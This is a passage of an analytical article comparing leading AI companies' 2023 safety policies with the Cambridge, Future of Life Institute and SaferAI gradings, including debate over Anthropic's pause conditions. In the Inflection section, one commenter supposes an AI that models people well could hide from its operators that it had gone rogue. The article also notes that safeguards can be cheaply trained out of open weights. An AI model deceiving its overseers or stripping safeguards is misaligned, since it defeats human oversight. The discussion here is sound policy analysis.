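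Meta (2023) did so most clearly under the heading on vulnerabilities, where it argued that openness makes AI safer because thousands of outside contributors can find risks and help fix them. It accepted that some models aren't suitable for open release. Under the next heading, on monitoring for misuse, its entire answer was "See response above." That response described feedback buttons in Meta's apps and several ways to report problems, including an email address for reporting people who broke the rules for using Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released that summer. These methods depend on somebody noticing the misuse and telling Meta, so a person running Llama 2 on a private computer could avoid them.

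On security, Meta promised to protect the weights of its unreleased frontier models. Meta took that limit from the July agreement with the US government, which covered "proprietary and unreleased" weights. But the promise protected less at Meta, which published its leading model, than it would have at a company that kept its weights private. Much of the rest was repetitive, and Meta explained four times, in nearly the same words, that it had joined the July agreement because it reflected what the company had been doing for years.

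Meta had tested whether its models could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and reported that the findings were marginal and that it had dealt with them. Gray had marked Microsoft down for not discussing such dangers, so Meta would rank above Microsoft if this were the only criterion.

Anyone with a model's weights can train away its safeguards. Anthropic estimated in the RSP that this would almost certainly cost less than 1% of what the model cost to train. Meta's tests were therefore more reassuring about what Llama 2 knew than about its safeguards.

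### Gray's doubts about ranking documents

After comparing the policies, Gray questioned how much anyone could learn from them. Unless a company resists the brief or gives "a concretely dumb answer", he wrote, "there isn't actually much to evaluate". He asked whether it mattered that one company offered at most $15,000 for reporting a flaw and another offered $20,000, and whether a company that gave no figure paid more or less.

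The companies were Microsoft and OpenAI, and the details support his doubt. Microsoft's new AI programme, which initially covered its AI-powered Bing search engine, offered up to $15,000. Its older programmes paid up to $100,000 for flaws in cloud services and up to $250,000 for flaws in its platforms. OpenAI paid between $200 and $20,000. DeepMind, Amazon and Meta stated no amounts. OpenAI would rank slightly ahead of Microsoft if a reviewer compared only their AI programmes, but far behind if the reviewer counted all of Microsoft's programmes. Even a generous bounty wouldn't show that a company was prepared to stop training a dangerous model.

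Gray concluded that a meaningful evaluation would probably have to include the companies' track records and other statements, which he and Soares had tried to consider to some degree. His doubts also made him very interested in Soares's proposal for independent actuaries. Soares had argued for it on similar grounds, writing that the companies' actual behavior and its consequences mattered, not the answers they wrote for governments.

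## Other gradings, readers' responses and the later record

Fifteen researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, had already assessed the policies practice by practice against the government's paper when Gray doubted that the policies contained much to evaluate. The researchers published the results as *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) in Cambridge. Soares quoted their ranking of the companies below his own and Gray's.

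### The Cambridge scoring

The reviewers gave a company 2 points for each of the paper's 42 practices that it met, 1 for each that it perhaps met, and 0 for the rest, for a maximum of 84 points. At least two people checked every score. The group included specialists in AI regulation, forecasting, alignment and the security of language models.

| Company | Cambridge score | Points out of 84 | Cambridge grade | Soares's place |
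|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | 3 |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | 4 |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | 2 |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | 5 |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | 6 |

One point is worth about 1.2%, so OpenAI finished one point behind DeepMind and Microsoft. The three companies would have tied if the reviewers had moved OpenAI from "fails" to "maybe meets" on one practice. Their order means very little, especially in what the reviewers called a rapid review. Anthropic's six-point lead is more robust, since a rival would have had to meet three practices that it had failed to catch up.

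Soares and the Cambridge reviewers put 12 of the 15 possible pairs among the six companies in the same order. They disagreed about the order of two pairs, OpenAI and DeepMind, and OpenAI and Microsoft. The reviewers tied DeepMind with Microsoft, while Soares put DeepMind slightly ahead. This is a lot of agreement for such different methods, but Soares had seen the Cambridge results before he published, so his ranking isn't independent confirmation of theirs.

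The two sides disagreed about OpenAI because they asked different questions. According to MIRI's version of the post, the Cambridge reviewers asked only whether a policy satisfied the government's requirements, while Soares wanted to know whether it was good. The reviewers called OpenAI's safety research excellent, but a company could earn at most 2 points for each practice. OpenAI lost points for not having published its RDP, and a few more on security. Gray was much more impressed by the same answer on research, and wasn't limited to 2 points.

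Equal weights also affected Anthropic. It lost most of its points on data controls, where the reviewers thought it had misread the government's question as being about users' data instead of training data in general. Soares considered checking training data a minor matter, so the mistake would have had little effect on Anthropic's place in his ranking.

The clearest weakness in the method is the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", for which all six companies got 2 out of 2. One critic thought this helped to inflate the scores, and that some companies were more than a hundred times better at it than others. Amazon, whose examples were mostly about fairness and privacy, got the same score as OpenAI, which had promised a fifth of its computing power to aligning superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues partly conceded the point and suggested that the government had written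 the item too broadly or vaguely.

Their method was better at finding gaps that all the companies shared. None of the six met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, which included being able to withdraw a model quickly, or the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data. Soares and Gray, who wrote mostly about the differences between companies, mentioned neither gap.

### Mowshowitz's review

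Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly series of posts on AI, reviewed the policies later in 2023. He summed up Soares's view of the government's request as "mostly good things, better than nothing, obviously not enough", and called Soares "the world's toughest crowd". He largely agreed with Soares about the companies. He put Anthropic first and OpenAI clearly second, and rejected Gray's view that the two were equal.

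Mowshowitz also complained that a table of grades, which he credited to the UK government, underrated OpenAI. He almost certainly meant the Cambridge scoring, which put OpenAI fourth. A reader responding to him discussed marks out of two, the Cambridge scale, and Mowshowitz guessed elsewhere in the review that CFI's reviewers had looked at individual points while he and others judged the policies as a whole. So his complaint doesn't apply to Soares, who also ranked OpenAI second. Mowshowitz thought the rest of the table's order was right.

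He was harsher than Gray about DeepMind. He liked its plan to watch for unexpectedly strong performance during training, but found nothing binding in the document and thought it was entirely about misuse. He was wrong about misuse, because DeepMind had also warned of unintended harm from alignment failures. Still, his response shows that Soares wasn't alone in his first impression of DeepMind, which Gray later talked him out of.

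He offered an excuse for Amazon that Soares and Gray hadn't, which was that the company wasn't building frontier models and so perhaps didn't yet need a real policy. He had no such excuse for Meta, whose answer he read as a polite way of saying that it didn't intend to act responsibly. He objected most to its refusal to promise that it would keep a sufficiently capable model's weights private.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's RSP was the document that mattered and that the company's other answers were diplomatic writing for a conference. If he was right, a reviewer who read only those answers would have missed the main reason to rank Anthropic first. But he thought the RSP was stronger on when Anthropic would withhold a model from customers than on when it would stop training one.

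### Did Anthropic name conditions for stopping?

Readers commenting on the LessWrong copy of Soares's post disagreed about whether Anthropic's scaling policy named the conditions for stopping, as METR's definition of such a policy requires.

One commenter thought Anthropic's position was considerably better than OpenAI's because Anthropic had a concrete policy with tests and commitments. A second agreed that a published policy was better than a promised one, but thought people were making the RSP sound firmer than it was. The second commenter quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had endorsed the same complaint from a user called Akash. Habryka didn't count Anthropic's safety requirements as a condition that might stop the company, since it was confident of meeting them.

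A third commenter had the impression from reading the RSP that Anthropic would stop if tests showed that a model had reached ASL-3 or soon would. The commenter described the policy as a conditional pause by design.

The critic replied that the conditions for starting again were too easy to meet. Anthropic had to publish a definition of ASL-4 and say how it would handle such models, but the RSP didn't require the plan to be good. Anthropic could announce that it would use "Constitutional AI 2.0", an imaginary successor to its existing training method, and then start again. The critic wanted commitments that Anthropic could fail to meet, such as solving a named problem in alignment and having the solution verified by an agreed method. On security, Anthropic could have stated how much a hostile state would have to spend to steal the model, and let an independent team test whether the defences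 were that strong.

The defender accepted that the section on ASL-4 was "an IOU", and predicted that when Anthropic published the definition, there would be a fight over whether it was right. But the defender argued that it made sense to set the rules one stage at a time, because nobody could see far enough ahead to write them all at once. The critic conceded that Anthropic's security commitments might be firmer than they looked, since a prediction market gave a 35% chance that they would make the company pause for at least a month.

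The details of the RSP support the defender's argument about stopping and the critic's argument about starting again. Anthropic's test for autonomy was a list of tasks, and a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. Passing half the tasks would trigger the pause. This threshold is specific enough for two observers to agree on whether a model had reached it. Paul Christiano, whom Anthropic had consulted about the tests, put the chance that the threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. He also called the tests extremely rough.

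Anthropic's obligations after the alarm were less certain. It could resume training if it concluded that the test had been too cautious, wrote a new one and confirmed that the model wasn't close to the next level of danger. Mowshowitz worried that Anthropic would be tempted to do this, but he saw that a company that can never cancel an alarm has a reason to avoid setting one off. If the model was dangerous, meeting the security standard could have taken Anthropic months, whereas the commitment to publish its plans for ASL-4 only required it to write a document.

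Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed part of the criticism in his remarks at the summit. He said he had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months, and he described RSPs as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. That description responded to the fear that companies would use voluntary policies to keep governments away, but it didn't tighten the conditions in the RSP.

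### Inflection, and whether to rank at all

In reply to Gray's comment on Inflection, which he and Soares had left out, a reader called trevor asked why an AI built around human psychology would be more dangerous than any other. Gray said it might become better at modelling what people think, which could help it work out its own situation sooner and hide better from its operators that it had gone rogue. Trevor wasn't convinced, arguing that any model trained on enough books would learn a great deal about people anyway. Mowshowitz didn't address this question because he found no content in Inflection's answer.

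The critic of the RSP thought that asking which companies were doing better than others was "mostly a distracting frame" for the time being. Some scaling policies were better than others, in the critic's view, but the whole approach seemed insufficient, and the critic wanted talented people to work on more ambitious government action instead. The critic also thought that ranking had the unfair side effect of drawing more than a fair share of criticism to Anthropic, because it had published something to criticise.

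Soares would probably have agreed with much of this, since he failed all six companies and preferred an indefinite pause. But he had still ranked them, and companies would seem to have little reason to improve their policies if reviewers only ever called them all inadequate. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues hoped their scores would encourage a "race to the top".

### What became of the policies

The comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI at the top of the ranking was provisional until OpenAI published its RDP, which it did in December 2023 as the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI now had a critical level of risk at which it would stop development, while Anthropic had still only sketched its ASL-4. Soares had preferred Anthropic mainly because it took the more dangerous levels seriously, so OpenAI had at least caught up on that ground. OpenAI would probably have moved into second place in the Cambridge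 scoring, where it needed only two more points, unless the reviewers had also credited Microsoft for relying on OpenAI's framework.

OpenAI did much worse on the part of its answer that Gray had admired most. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team ten months after announcing it. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported that it never received the promised 20%. This failure is evidence for Soares's order over Gray's, which ranked OpenAI and Anthropic equally.

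OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, adding that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By then the leading companies' policies had become much alike. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and finds that each company makes essentially the same promise to test for dangerous abilities during development and reduce any risk found to an acceptable level before deploying the model. All three tracked biological threats, cyberattacks and AI that can develop AI on its own. Persuasion, which had been on OpenAI's list in October 2023, was no longer among the shared concerns. The frameworks dealt more with misuse than with misalignment, the danger that worried MIRI most.

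Anthropic's advantage in 2023 was that it had published conditions for pausing, but it has since retreated from them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), where it urges Anthropic to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3 of the RSP. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own when a model approached a danger threshold, and some of the four companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

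*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends looser commitments. It argues that such policies could be useful in two ways without being "ironclad". A company would work to meet a standard it had publicly set itself, because missing it would be embarrassing. Companies would also try out safety measures that governments could later require, which is close to what Amodei said at the summit.

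The retreat does little damage to the second purpose, since a regulator can copy a safety measure whether or not the company that invented it had promised to pause. It does more damage to the first. Embarrassment works on a company that misses its own standard, but much less on one that rewrites the standard first, and less still when its main competitors are doing the same. The commenters who doubted in 2023 that the RSP would ever stop Anthropic argued about how strict its conditions were and paid less attention to how easily Anthropic could change them.

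By mid-2026, the companies were again discussing a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found these statements heavily conditional, because companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time and on terms that each could verify. No company offered to pause first, and none had said what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

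Meta, by contrast, has improved from a much lower starting point. It had no scaling policy in 2023 but now publishes a safety framework. The latest version gives more detail on identifying risks and includes some provisions on loss of control. Meta also pays outsiders who report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. The institute still wanted it to set measurable thresholds and arrange audits.

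### Later ratings

The institute's index is the closest to a repeat of Soares's ranking, but it covers much more. Its July 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six areas, including how models perform on safety benchmarks, how companies respond to serious incidents, whether they protect whistleblowers and how they deal with the military. Seven experts graded each company on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The index covers track records as well as documents, as Gray had thought a meaningful evaluation would need to.

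The overall scores below use the American grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The July 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | D |
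| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | C- | F |

In both years the four companies finished in the same order as in Soares's ranking. The institute didn't grade Microsoft or Amazon, so the index can't be used to settle whether Soares or Gray was right about the gaps around Microsoft. A match by luck is unlikely, since four companies can finish in 24 orders, but the graders may have shared Soares's outlook. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several members of its panel have significant concerns about advanced AI.

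Another rating from 2025 agreed only about the top of the ranking. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how well companies manage risk, gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 33%, but put Meta at 22%, just ahead of DeepMind at 20%. Its founder, Siméon Campos, explained that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. Whether Meta ranks last among these four companies therefore depends partly on how much a reviewer values written commitments, where Meta has improved, compared with everything else a company does.

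It may also depend on how a reviewer treats published model weights. Mistral, the French company that came last in the 2026 index, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models. It argued that businesses using such models can build in the controls they need, and that independent scrutiny is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. Meta made much the same case to the British government in 2023. Both arguments have the same weakness, because customers who can add controls can also remove them.

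The index's existential safety section is the closest to Soares's standard. It covers a company's strategy for the most extreme risks, its research on those risks, and how it monitors and controls its models. Anthropic and OpenAI tied for the highest grade in this section, a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F. Anthropic and OpenAI had also tied for the highest grade in Gray's ranking.
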